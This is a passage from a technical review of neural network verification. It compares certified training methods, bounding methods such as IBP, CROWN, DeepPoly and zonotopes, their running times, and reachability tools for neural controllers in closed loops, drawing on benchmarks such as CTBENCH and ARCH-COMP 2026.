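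Increasing width from half to 16 times the usual size kept raising the share of certified training images, though by less and less, and τ declined only gradually. On test images at ε = 2/255, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 60.87% to 62.03% for IBP-R and from 62.84% to 63.28% for SABR. For IBP at ε = 8/255, however, Mao and colleagues report a drop from 34.17% to 33.98%, which contradicts their statement that width helped in every setting.

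### Propagating smaller boxes

SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the drop in accuracy by running IBP on a smaller box. It uses a PGD attack to find an input with a high loss, then propagates a box of radius λε around that input, inside the original box. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training. In the running example, the error in IBP's upper bound equalled the width of the box in x2, so λ = 0.4 would cut that error to 40% of its size.

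The resulting loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, since a worse input may lie outside the small box. The proofs remain sound because the verifier checks the full box after training.

Mao and colleagues lowered λ step by step on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. Standard and certified accuracy both improved until λ reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5. When they varied ε as well, τ depended mainly on the size of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε itself. IBP training at a large ε therefore raises τ more than robustness requires.

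Related methods mix the two kinds of training in other ways. TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and a PGD attack for the rest, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) · (PGD loss) + α · (IBP loss),

and CC-IBP takes the same weighted average of the score differences before computing the loss. The best α depends on ε. In *CTBENCH*, which covers most of these methods, networks with higher certified accuracy always had lower τ at the smaller perturbation sizes, and the best had τ close to 0. At the larger sizes there was no clear relation.

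IBP training tends to switch neurons off, since a neuron that is inactive on the whole box adds no error. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, *CTBENCH* found even fewer active neurons with the newer methods TAPS and MTL-IBP than with IBP, although both had higher standard and certified accuracy. Keeping more neurons active therefore does not explain their higher accuracy here.

### Certified training up to 2026

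Many published comparisons between these methods partly reflect how carefully each team tuned its settings. *CTBENCH* retrained the main methods with shared code, tuned them all, and corrected errors in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using statistics from a batch of examples.

Kaulen and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark. They kept every setting that no other beat on both standard and certified accuracy. The table shows the results they selected for comparison with *CTBENCH*, along with those of a newer method from De Palma. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

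| Method | Source | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | *CTBENCH* | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | *CTBENCH* | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | *CTBENCH* | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% / 64.44% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
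| MTL-IBP | *CTBENCH* | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| CC-IBP with distillation | De Palma | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% |

At ε = 2/255, the newer methods exceed IBP by about 8 percentage points in certified accuracy and more than 10 points in standard accuracy. At 8/255, their certified accuracy is practically the same as that of well-tuned IBP, and their standard accuracy is only a few points higher. A network of the same architecture with standard training classifies 91.27% of the images correctly.

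CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 2/255 rose by almost 9 points. The *CTBENCH* version bounds the training loss directly to save computation. Besides tuning, Kaulen and colleagues left out this shortcut on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 rose from 27.73% to 30.67%.

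Some of these figures are too optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they tuned on separate images, all the results at 2/255 and almost all at 8/255 were worse.

The last row uses distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. De Palma trains a teacher network on adversarial attacks, then adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that trains the new network's last hidden layer to match the teacher's. At 2/255, this raised standard accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9, though standard accuracy stayed below the teacher's 88.23%. At 8/255, only standard accuracy clearly improved. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes a simpler version in which the new network imitates the teacher's class scores and the IBP loss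 stays unchanged.

Networks trained with different methods also tend to fail certification on the same images. At ε = 0.3, the verifier could not certify any of six MNIST networks in *CTBENCH*, each trained with a different method, on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures were independent, almost no image would fail for all six networks.

### Subtracting one monotone network from another

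IBP is exact on a network with only non-negative weights and increasing activations, but the output of such a network can never fall when an input rises. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore propose subtracting one network of this kind from another, f = g − h. For a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, the enclosure is

[g(a) − h(b), g(b) − h(a)].

Computing the range takes about as long as evaluating the network twice, whatever the depth. IBP returns the same range because no terms cancel inside g or h. The only error comes from the subtraction, which is done as if g and h received independent inputs, when they receive the same one.

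The size of that error depends on the choice of g and h. On [0,2], the function 1 − |x − 1| has range [0,1]. Writing it as g − h with g = x and h = 2·ReLU(x − 1) gives the enclosure [−2,2], while g = min(x, 1) and h = ReLU(x − 1) give [−1,1].

No other choice of g and h gives a narrower enclosure for this function. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is at least the function's total variation, the largest sum of its rises and falls along a path on which no input decreases. Here the function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the width is at least 2, twice the exact width.

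In the running example, this limit means that no version of y built this way can have a narrower enclosure than IBP's original [0,4]. Along the path (−1,−1), (0,−1), (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), the output y takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the absolute changes between them add up to 4.

To find a good division, training minimizes the usual squared prediction error plus β times the enclosure's width. On a one-input test function, the average width ratio fell from 1.82 at β = 0 to 1.02 at β = 0.01 and 1.00 at β = 0.2, with little change in accuracy. At β = 1, the ratio could not fall further, so training could narrow the enclosure only by flattening the function, and the share of variance that the network explained fell from about 98% to 94%.

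They also compared bounding methods on this function, using networks with four and eight layers.

| Method | Width ratio, 4 layers | Width ratio, 8 layers | Time, 4 layers | Time, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluations | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.12 ms | 0.21 ms |
| IBP | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.21 ms | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.13 | 1.26 | 13.7 ms | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,070 ms | 4,330 ms |
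| Zonotope | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0.17 ms | 0.69 ms |

The zonotope times come from a different program, in which the two evaluations took 0.01 and 0.02 ms. All the ratios may be slightly too high, because Fingerhut and colleagues estimated the exact ranges from samples. The fall from 1.17 to 1.05 is also uncertain, because the two values are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.08. The increases for CROWN and zonotopes are much larger than the variation between runs.

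In shallow networks, the new design can be far looser than zonotopes. In a separate test with an input radius of 0.05, its width ratio with two layers was 5.92, compared with 1.08 for zonotopes. The two methods were close with six layers, at 1.13 for the new design and 1.24 for zonotopes, and with eight layers the ratios were 1.19 and 1.38. The new design had a larger advantage in a test with 100 inputs, where its ratio was 1.17 and the zonotope ratio was 360, although only two of those inputs had a nonlinear effect on the target function.

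The constraint on the weights increased errors considerably in some cases. For the function of one input, four-layer networks left about 1% of the variance unexplained with the constraint, compared with 0.02% without it. Fingerhut and colleagues write that the constraint does not sacrifice accuracy, because the explained share of variance never fell by more than about one percentage point. The other tests used a pendulum and a system of water tanks. All of the tests were regression tasks, so the design remains untested on image classification.

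## Comparisons of methods on the same network

Certified training changes a network's weights as well as its bounds. To measure the effect of the bounding method alone, researchers must run every method on the same weights, test inputs and perturbations. A fair comparison of running times also needs the same hardware, software and time limit.

### Four measures

The width ratio is the width of an enclosure divided by the width of the exact range. It is the most direct measure of how tight the bounds are, but it requires the exact range. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a fixed ε. It equals 100% minus the verified error used in earlier sections. The largest certified radius is the largest ε at which the proof for one input still succeeds. The fourth measure is time per input.

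A small difference in the width of the bounds can determine whether a method proves robustness. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.1 at the original image and the worst allowed perturbation lowers this lead by 1, so the network is robust. A method that overestimates the drop by 5% computes 1.05 and proves robustness, while one that overestimates it by 15% computes 1.15 and fails. If every test image had these values, certified accuracy would be 100% with the first method and 0% with the second. If the lead were 3 on every image and the drop were the same, certified accuracy would be 100% with both.

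The largest certified radius reflects the difference in width more accurately. If the computed drop is proportional to the size of the perturbation, the two methods certify radii of 1.05ε and 0.96ε. Researchers usually find this radius by bisection, which assumes that a proof at one radius implies a proof at every smaller one. This is true for IBP, because a smaller input box never produces a larger output box, but it can fail for CROWN with the area rule. In the running example, slope 0 gives y a lower bound of 0 when both inputs range over [−1,1]. If x1 is limited to [−0.9,1], u becomes slightly larger than |l|, the rule switches to slope 1, and the lower bound drops to −1.8.

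Certified accuracy alone can also mislead when the networks differ. On one benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP training gave the strongest guarantees among networks with high standard accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP gave better trade-offs among networks with high certified accuracy. A ranking by best certified accuracy would not show the advantage of IBP and CROWN-IBP at high standard accuracy.

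### A decoder for images sent by radio

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compares IBP, DeepPoly and α-CROWN on the same networks, using one software library and one graphics processor. The networks belong to a system that sends images by radio. An encoder network turns an image into a short list of complex numbers, which the transmitter sends as radio symbols. A decoder network reconstructs the image from the distorted symbols that arrive. The verifier bounds the decoder's mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between original and reconstructed pixel values.

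The largest decoder has five layers and 143,400 parameters, and takes 256 symbols as input. Le and colleagues trained it normally on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. The penalty reduced their estimate of this constant from 215.6 to 25.5 but made the reconstructions somewhat worse.

In the hardest test, the receiver could misjudge the phase of the signal by up to 10 degrees, an error that rotates all the symbols by the same unknown angle. Le and colleagues tested ten images at five noise levels, giving 50 cases. They checked each case against seven error limits between 0.25 and 0.40, using two descriptions of the input region, which makes 700 claims.

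| Method | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, Lipschitz penalty | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepPoly | – | 211 | 0.10 |
| α-CROWN | 0 | 211 | 0.11 |

DeepPoly and α-CROWN proved the same 211 claims. The first pass of α-CROWN is equivalent to DeepPoly, and the program stops as soon as a bound meets the limit. All 211 proofs came from that first pass, so the times in the table do not include slope optimisation. The 700 claims are not independent, because each case appears with seven different limits.

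One description of the input region gives each of the 512 real coordinates its own interval, wide enough to cover the rotation. This allows every symbol to rotate by a different angle, which creates a dependency problem before the decoder's first layer. The other description makes the rotation an input, with only two coordinates, and adds an affine layer that applies it to the known symbols. DeepPoly proved 19 claims with the first description and 192 with the second. IBP proved none with either. Even with the second, it encloses the added layer's output in a box, which discards the information that all the symbols share one angle.

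A count of proofs can miss cases where IBP gives the tighter bound. With ordinary training, DeepPoly's bound on the large decoder's error was above 1 at every noise level. The decoder's last layer is a sigmoid, so IBP's bound cannot exceed 1 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. IBP's bound would therefore be tighter than DeepPoly's, although still too loose to prove anything useful.

### How training changes the gap

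The next table combines these results with those of Salman et al. and Lyu et al. from earlier sections, converted into percentages of cases proved. Each row uses one network and one set of inputs, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. The linear bounds come from α-CROWN for the decoder, the method of Wong and Kolter for the MNIST networks, and CROWN-LBP with slope 0 for the CIFAR-10 network.

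| Network | Training | Perturbation | IBP | Linear bounds | Triangle | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, 5 layers | Ordinary | 10° | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Decoder, 5 layers | Lipschitz penalty | 10° | 0% | 30% | – | – |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | Ordinary | 0.03 | – | 24% | 34% | 51–80% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | Adversarial | 0.1 | – | 29% | 38% | 66–84% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | Certified | 0.1 | – | 82% | 83% | 86% |
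| CIFAR-10, convolutional | IBP | 8/255 | 29.9% | 30.0% | – | – |

On networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the exact solver proved robustness for more than twice as many MNIST images as the linear bounds did. On networks with certified training, the two methods differed by only 4 percentage points. No row has a result for every method, and the networks with exact results are small.

Adversarial training may widen the gap between IBP and zonotopes. Szász and Bánhelyi measured output widths for three networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using input intervals 0.02 wide. With adversarial training at ε = 0.1, the interval bounds were about 1,600 times as wide as the affine (zonotope) bounds, compared with 185 times for ordinary training. Adversarial training narrowed the affine bounds from 0.19 to 0.06 but widened the interval bounds from 35 to 96. This may be because it reduces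 the true change in the output while leaving large contributions that cancel each other, and IBP cannot account for the cancellation. These figures may be unreliable because the study's two zonotope-like methods gave inconsistent widths, as explained in an earlier section.

The ranking also changed with the size of the input box. Szász and Bánhelyi tested another method, which keeps separate lower and upper expressions for each neuron. On all four ordinarily trained networks, its output bounds were wider than the affine method's at the smaller input width. At five times that width, its bounds were narrower on three of the four networks.

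A network with low certified accuracy may still be robust. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, *CTBENCH* reports the share of images that the verifier certified and the share on which the network withstood an attack, and the true robust share lies between them.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% | about 0% | 98.97% |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.27% |
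| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% | 98.21% | 98.23% |
| SABR | 99.08% | 98.40% | 98.47% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.58% |

The two shares differ by 0.01 percentage points (one image in 10,000) for the IBP-trained network and by almost 99 points for the PGD-trained network. The figure of about 0% is extrapolated from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify.

The certified shares in this table combine what IBP proves alone with what branch and bound adds. The proportions probably depend on the training method. On the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network above, tighter bounds added almost nothing, although splitting could still have added more. By contrast, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that IBP certified a negligible share of images for PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, after training with SABR, CC-IBP or MTL-IBP. If the networks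 in *CTBENCH* behave similarly, most of the proofs for these newer methods must come from tighter bounds or splitting. SABR-trained networks also had lower τ than IBP-trained ones, which is consistent with this. To measure the proportions directly, researchers would have to certify the same network with IBP alone, then again with branch and bound.

### Running times within one program

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) presents Neuton, a framework that turns short descriptions of bounding methods into programs. Because one framework generates all the programs, their running times are easier to compare. The table lists these times in seconds for a batch of ten inputs on five of the nine test networks.

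| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| N3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| N5 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 2.97 |
| N7 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| N9 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.28 | 3.67 |

DeepPoly took 11 to 33 times as long as IBP across the nine networks, and DeepZ took 2 to 12 times as long as IBP. DeepZ was faster than CROWN-IBP on the first seven networks but slower on the last two.

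Other comparisons of CROWN with IBP give similar ratios of running time. Lyu and colleagues measured a ratio of about 40. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured 0.023 seconds for CROWN and 0.001 for IBP on a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, though the IBP time is rounded too heavily to give an exact ratio. α-CROWN takes much longer because it optimises the slopes. In tests by Fingerhut and colleagues, it took roughly 900 to 1,800 times as long as IBP.

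The ratios also depend on the hardware. On the normally trained six-layer network of Szász and Bánhelyi, the method with separate lower and upper expressions took 5 times as long as intervals on a GPU (0.0061 versus 0.0012 seconds) and 600 times as long on a CPU (25.21 versus 0.042 seconds).

More computation does not always give tighter bounds. Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues compared four methods on six neural controllers in *BERN-NN-IBF*. Two of the methods, BERN-NN and its successor BERN-NN-IBF, bound each ReLU with Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients give bounds on the polynomial's range. The table gives the output width divided by the volume of the input box, averaged over five boxes.

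| Controller | Symbolic intervals | α-CROWN | BERN-NN | BERN-NN-IBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | 3.64 | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 9.79 | 8.57 | 9.63 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8.55 | 15.87 | 8.92 | 7.16 |
| 5 | 53.39 | 77.73 | 54.81 | 42.75 |
| 6 | 2.80 | 3.26 | 3.45 | 2.14 |

α-CROWN took between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, compared with about 0.01 seconds for symbolic intervals, but gave wider outputs on four of the six controllers. This may be because symbolic intervals can relax a neuron's lower and upper expressions separately, each over its own range. Fatnassi and colleagues write that BERN-NN-IBF always gave the most accurate bounds, but their figures show this for only three of the six controllers. Dividing by volume also gives the smallest boxes the most weight in the averages, because a box's volume usually grows much faster than the output width.

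### The same method in different programs

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scepter, which builds on Neuton. Many steps of a bounding method, such as deciding which entries of a coefficient matrix are always zero, depend only on the network's architecture. Scepter performs these steps once for each architecture and generates a program for the remaining arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, this does not change the bounds.

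The comparison of Scepter with existing tools covered 44 networks, and every method ran on the same graphics processor. The table shows how many times as long as Scepter the other tools took on the networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons. Each figure is a geometric mean over the networks that both Scepter and the other tool completed.

| Tool | IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | 25.7 | – | 8.5 |
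| IVAN | 1.6 | 2.9 | 22.3 |
| Neuton | 13.9 | 15.3 | 32.0 |

IVAN was much faster than auto_LiRPA at computing IBP bounds but slower at computing DeepPoly bounds, so the ratio of DeepPoly's running time to IBP's was about 40 times as high in IVAN as in auto_LiRPA. The relative speed of two methods therefore depends on their implementations as much as on the methods themselves. On CPUs, ERAN, an older tool, took on average 87 times as long as Scepter for DeepPoly and 522 times as long for DeepZ.

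Averages over networks that both tools completed also exclude the hardest cases. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, auto_LiRPA completed IBP on the two largest networks, ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and VGG-16 with 13.6 million. None of the existing DeepPoly programs completed either network, while Scepter completed both. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. Even in Scepter, the largest network DeepZ completed was ResNet18, with 558,000 neurons.

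A faster program can also prove more properties within a time limit when the verifier splits the input box. Singh and colleagues ran the same splitting procedure with DeepPoly bounds from Scepter and from auto_LiRPA on 80 stability properties of a drone controller. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, the verifier proved all 80 with Scepter and only 12 with auto_LiRPA. This difference depends on the limit. Scepter needed at most 19 seconds per property, and it was about six times as fast on the properties that both proved. At that ratio, auto_LiRPA would need about 110 seconds for the slowest property, so it might have proved all 80 with a limit of two minutes. On another benchmark with a 100-second limit, Scepter decided 33 of 36 problems and auto_LiRPA decided 32.

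### Results that are not comparable

Faza and colleagues trained a separate network for each bounding method, so their accuracy figures reflect both training and bounding. They compared the computed intervals with the range of the function the network was supposed to learn, not with the network's own range. With 100 training examples, the average ratio of the two widths was 0.93 for IBP and 0.73 for CROWN. Sound bounds cannot be narrower than the network's own range, so a ratio measured against that range would be at least 1. The lower values mean that the computed intervals were narrower on average than the target intervals, not that the bounds were unsound.

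*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier et al., 2025) uses IBP to bound the greatest economic benefit that a power grid can achieve. The calculation has the same kinds of steps as a ReLU network, but its weights are not trained. For grids with up to 617 nodes, the researchers could compare the IBP bound with the exact optimum. The average gap was below 3.98% for every grid size, and the largest was 22.56%.

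These gaps divide the error of one bound by the exact value, so adding a constant to the output changes them, although it doesn't change width ratios. In the running example, the IBP upper bound is 4 and the true maximum is 2, so the gap is 100%. If the output were y + 100, the bound would be 104 and the maximum 102. The gap would then be about 2%, but the width ratio would still be 2.

### Depth and exact ranges

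Few comparisons vary only network depth. Le and colleagues tested three decoders, but the largest has more layers, inputs and parameters than the smallest.

Recurrent networks come closer to isolating the effect of depth because they apply the same weights at every step. Xie and Alanwar measured the largest certified radius as the number of steps between the perturbed input and the output increased. On an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, forward linear bounds certified a radius 2.37 times as large as IBP's at one step and 246 times as large at 16 steps. This is direct evidence that the advantage over IBP can grow quickly with depth, although repeated weights may behave differently from the separate weights of an ordinary deep network.

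Tighter methods can also fail at long distances. On a GRU, another recurrent network, forward linear bounds certified 2.75 times the radius of IBP at one step but no radius at 16 steps. In one test, CROWN-IBP certified no radius at 128 steps on any document, even though the search tried radii as small as 10^−12. α-CROWN certified about four to six times the radius of IBP at one step, but in a separate test its search ended in non-finite numbers every time.

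Exact ranges are also rare. Like Fingerhut and colleagues, Fatnassi and colleagues estimated them from samples, using 100,000 for the ACAS Xu networks. Such estimates can make enclosures look looser than they are.

This problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. For example, a function that adds up five inputs, each between −1 and 1, has an exact range of [−5,5]. In each direction, 100,000 random samples typically reach about 4.5, so an exact enclosure would appear about 10% too wide. With 784 inputs, the exact range is [−784,784], but the samples typically reach only about 71 in each direction, so an exact enclosure would appear 11 times as wide as it should be.

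Sampling can still put an upper limit on how loose a bound is. Le and colleagues sent one image from each of ten classes over a real radio link, 30 times each. The certified error bounds were 1.5 to 2.6 times the largest observed errors. If the link stayed within the modelled noise, the true maximum error for each image lies between the largest observed error and the certified bound, so none of the ten bounds can be more than about 2.6 times the true maximum.

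## Neural networks inside control loops

A neural network that steers a vehicle or balances a pendulum runs in a loop. At each step, it reads the state of the physical system, called the plant, and outputs a control input u, which changes the state it reads next. To prove that the vehicle never hits an obstacle, a verifier has to enclose every state that this loop can reach, one step at a time.

Feedback adds two sources of error to those inside the network. First, the control input depends on the state it acts on, so a verifier that encloses them separately runs into the dependency problem. Second, each step's enclosure is the next step's input, so excess width at one step widens all later enclosures.

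A loop with one state variable shows both effects:

x(k+1) = x(k) − u,  u = 0.5·x(k).

The controller halves the state at every step. If x starts in [−1,1], the radius of its range after ten steps is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. A verifier that treats x and u as independent puts u in [−0.5,0.5], subtracts this interval from [−1,1], and gets [−1.5,1.5]. Its computed radius grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and reaches about 58 after ten steps.

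The interval for u is exact for the given interval of x, so the whole error comes from the subtraction, and a better bounding method for the network would not help. If the verifier writes x as a zonotope factor ε, then u = 0.5ε and x − u = 0.5ε, which is exact.

With several state variables, the relations among them matter too. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to bound the controller and the plant as one computation, which preserves the link between state and control within a step. But the wrapping effect returns if the verifier then encloses the new state in a box, as in Xie and Alanwar's shrinking rotation.

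A verifier can avoid these boxes by bounding several steps together, as if they were one deep network. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, tried this with CROWN on ten steps of a randomly initialised network that stood in for the plant. The resulting sets were slightly tighter than those from their own step-by-step method, DiffReach, but took about 100 times as long to compute.

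### Between the network and the plant

Most plants follow differential equations, while a digital controller reads the state at fixed time steps and holds u constant in between. Verifiers therefore alternate between a method for networks and a method for differential equations. For the plant, they often use Taylor models, which represent the state as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

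*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) explains that chaining two existing tools is sound but often too loose, because each conversion between their set representations loses dependencies. NNV, the star-set tool, worked this way on a unicycle benchmark with 50 control steps. Its sets widened quickly, and it ran out of memory before finishing.

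The tool JuliaReach converts the state's Taylor model into a zonotope before each pass through the network, keeping the linear terms and enclosing everything else in a box. After the pass, it returns to the original Taylor model for the state and replaces only the control inputs, which preserves the relations among state variables. But it gives the new control inputs their own variables, which removes their link to the state. If it works as described, JuliaReach would also multiply the radius by 1.5 in the one-variable loop. It can compensate by splitting the initial set. With 100 pieces, the radius after ten steps would be about 0.58 instead of 58.

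Zonotopes can preserve the dependency between the state and the control input if the verifier tracks which factors they share. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) does this by giving every factor a unique label, so linear terms can still cancel when the plant combines the state and the input.

CORA, which includes the method of Kochdumper and colleagues, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. The formulas for x and u contain the same factors, and CORA stacks x and u into one set, treating u as an extra state variable that stays constant until the next sample. This preserves products of factors as well as linear terms. CORA loses information when it adds new factors for the neurons' approximation errors and when it reduces the number of terms.

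Products matter when a controller compensates for curvature in the plant. Suppose the plant computes 0.5x + x² − u and the controller outputs u = x², so the state again halves at each step. With x in [−1,1], the closest parallel lines that enclose x² are horizontal, at heights 0 and 1. A verifier that describes u by these lines cannot cancel the x² terms, and its upper bound on the next state is 1.5 instead of 0.5. On [−0.1,0.1], the bound is 0.06 instead of 0.05, so splitting the initial set helps here too.

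CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on u using CROWN or α-CROWN, then combines them symbolically with the plant's Taylor models, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). This preserves the linear part of the relationship between state and control but drops the curvature. Shen and Chou write that tools of this kind, including CROWN-Reach, typically pass only intervals between the network and plant analyses, for example by converting the Taylor model to intervals before running CROWN. The two accounts may describe different steps, because CROWN needs a box to compute its linear bounds, but the bounds are still functions of the state.

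Linear bounds computed over a box must also hold for combinations of state variables that never occur. DiffReach avoids this by adding the linear part of the Taylor model to the network as an extra first layer, so CROWN traces its bounds back to the Taylor model's variables. DiffReach also gives the upper and lower bounds the same slope, so the result is again a linear Taylor model.

The first of immrax's two methods encloses the state in a box whose sides move continuously. A trajectory can leave the box only through a face, so immrax can bound how fast the upper end of a variable's interval rises by considering only states where that variable is at its upper end. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) combines this idea with CROWN. In a continuous version of the one-variable loop, with x changing at the rate −u, u is exactly half the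 upper end on the upper face, so the interval shrinks as it should. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes network bounds that CROWN computes for a whole box and that remain valid on every part of it, including its faces. The method still drops all relations among different state variables.

When Shen and Chou ran tests on a quadrotor's equations of motion, immrax's interval method was slightly faster than DiffReach but much looser. Up to 95% of its runs overflowed and returned sets of infinite volume. The second method in immrax uses polytopes instead of boxes, together with CROWN lines of equal slope and a linear approximation of the plant around a central trajectory. It can therefore preserve linear relations, but it needs more computation.

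Both methods assume that the controller reacts continuously, with no pause between samples. A proof for a continuous controller does not carry over to one that updates at intervals, or vice versa, because the two can behave differently. For example, if x changes at the rate −u, the controller u = 2.5x drives x to 0 when it operates continuously. If it updates once per second, each step multiplies x by −1.5 and the loop is unstable.

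### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual event for tools that verify dynamical systems. In 2026, the category for neural controllers had four tools and 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. All the tools ran on the same server, but each team chose its own settings. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the event does not rank the tools.

The table gives the seconds each tool took to prove a specification. A dash means that the report lists no result.

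| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| TORA, tanh | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.65 | 4.1 | Violated |
| Double pendulum, less robust | Unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
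| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Unclear |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard | 411.6 | 134.9 | Not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |

In TORA, a rotating weight stabilises a cart attached to a spring. The three set-based tools also showed that the airplane controller and the second double-pendulum controller violate their specifications. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, all three proved some starting conditions safe and others unsafe.

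All four tools proved four of the specifications. On three of these, immrax was the fastest. JuliaReach took about three to four times as long, and the other two tools took 24 to 164 times as long. On the fourth, the robust navigation controller, immrax was the slowest and had to split the initial set into 225 pieces. It used its interval method only for the cruise-control proof and used polytopes for the other three. The results are therefore weak evidence for intervals in closed loops, and the continuous controller also makes the comparisons inexact.

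On the single pendulum, the choice between a sampled and a continuous controller can change the answer. Three tools proved that with the sampled controller the pendulum's angle stays in the required range from 0.5 seconds onwards, but in a simulation of the continuous controller from one corner of the initial set, the angle enters that range too late. The result for attitude control is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues mark it as a violation in their table but describe a proof in their text. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already identified these two benchmarks as the ones where immrax's results differed from those of the other tools.

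The quadrotor results are consistent with the idea that preserving more dependencies helps. CORA took 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for an initial set whose intervals were 1% as wide. The double pendulum results don't fit this idea, because CORA could not decide the case with the less robust controller, while CROWN-Reach proved it with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72.

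Running times also depend on how the tools are implemented. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, and its time on the TORA benchmark with the ReLU controller fell from 232 seconds in 2025 to 66 seconds in 2026 on the same hardware.

Training also had a large effect. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one.

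The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand neurons, so much of the difficulty comes from the loop. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved this benchmark only for an initial set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the original volume, and no other tool proved it. No tool proved the spacecraft docking benchmark for its full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, but CORA's enclosure also exploded over time while the simulations stayed stable.

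### Proving that trajectories converge

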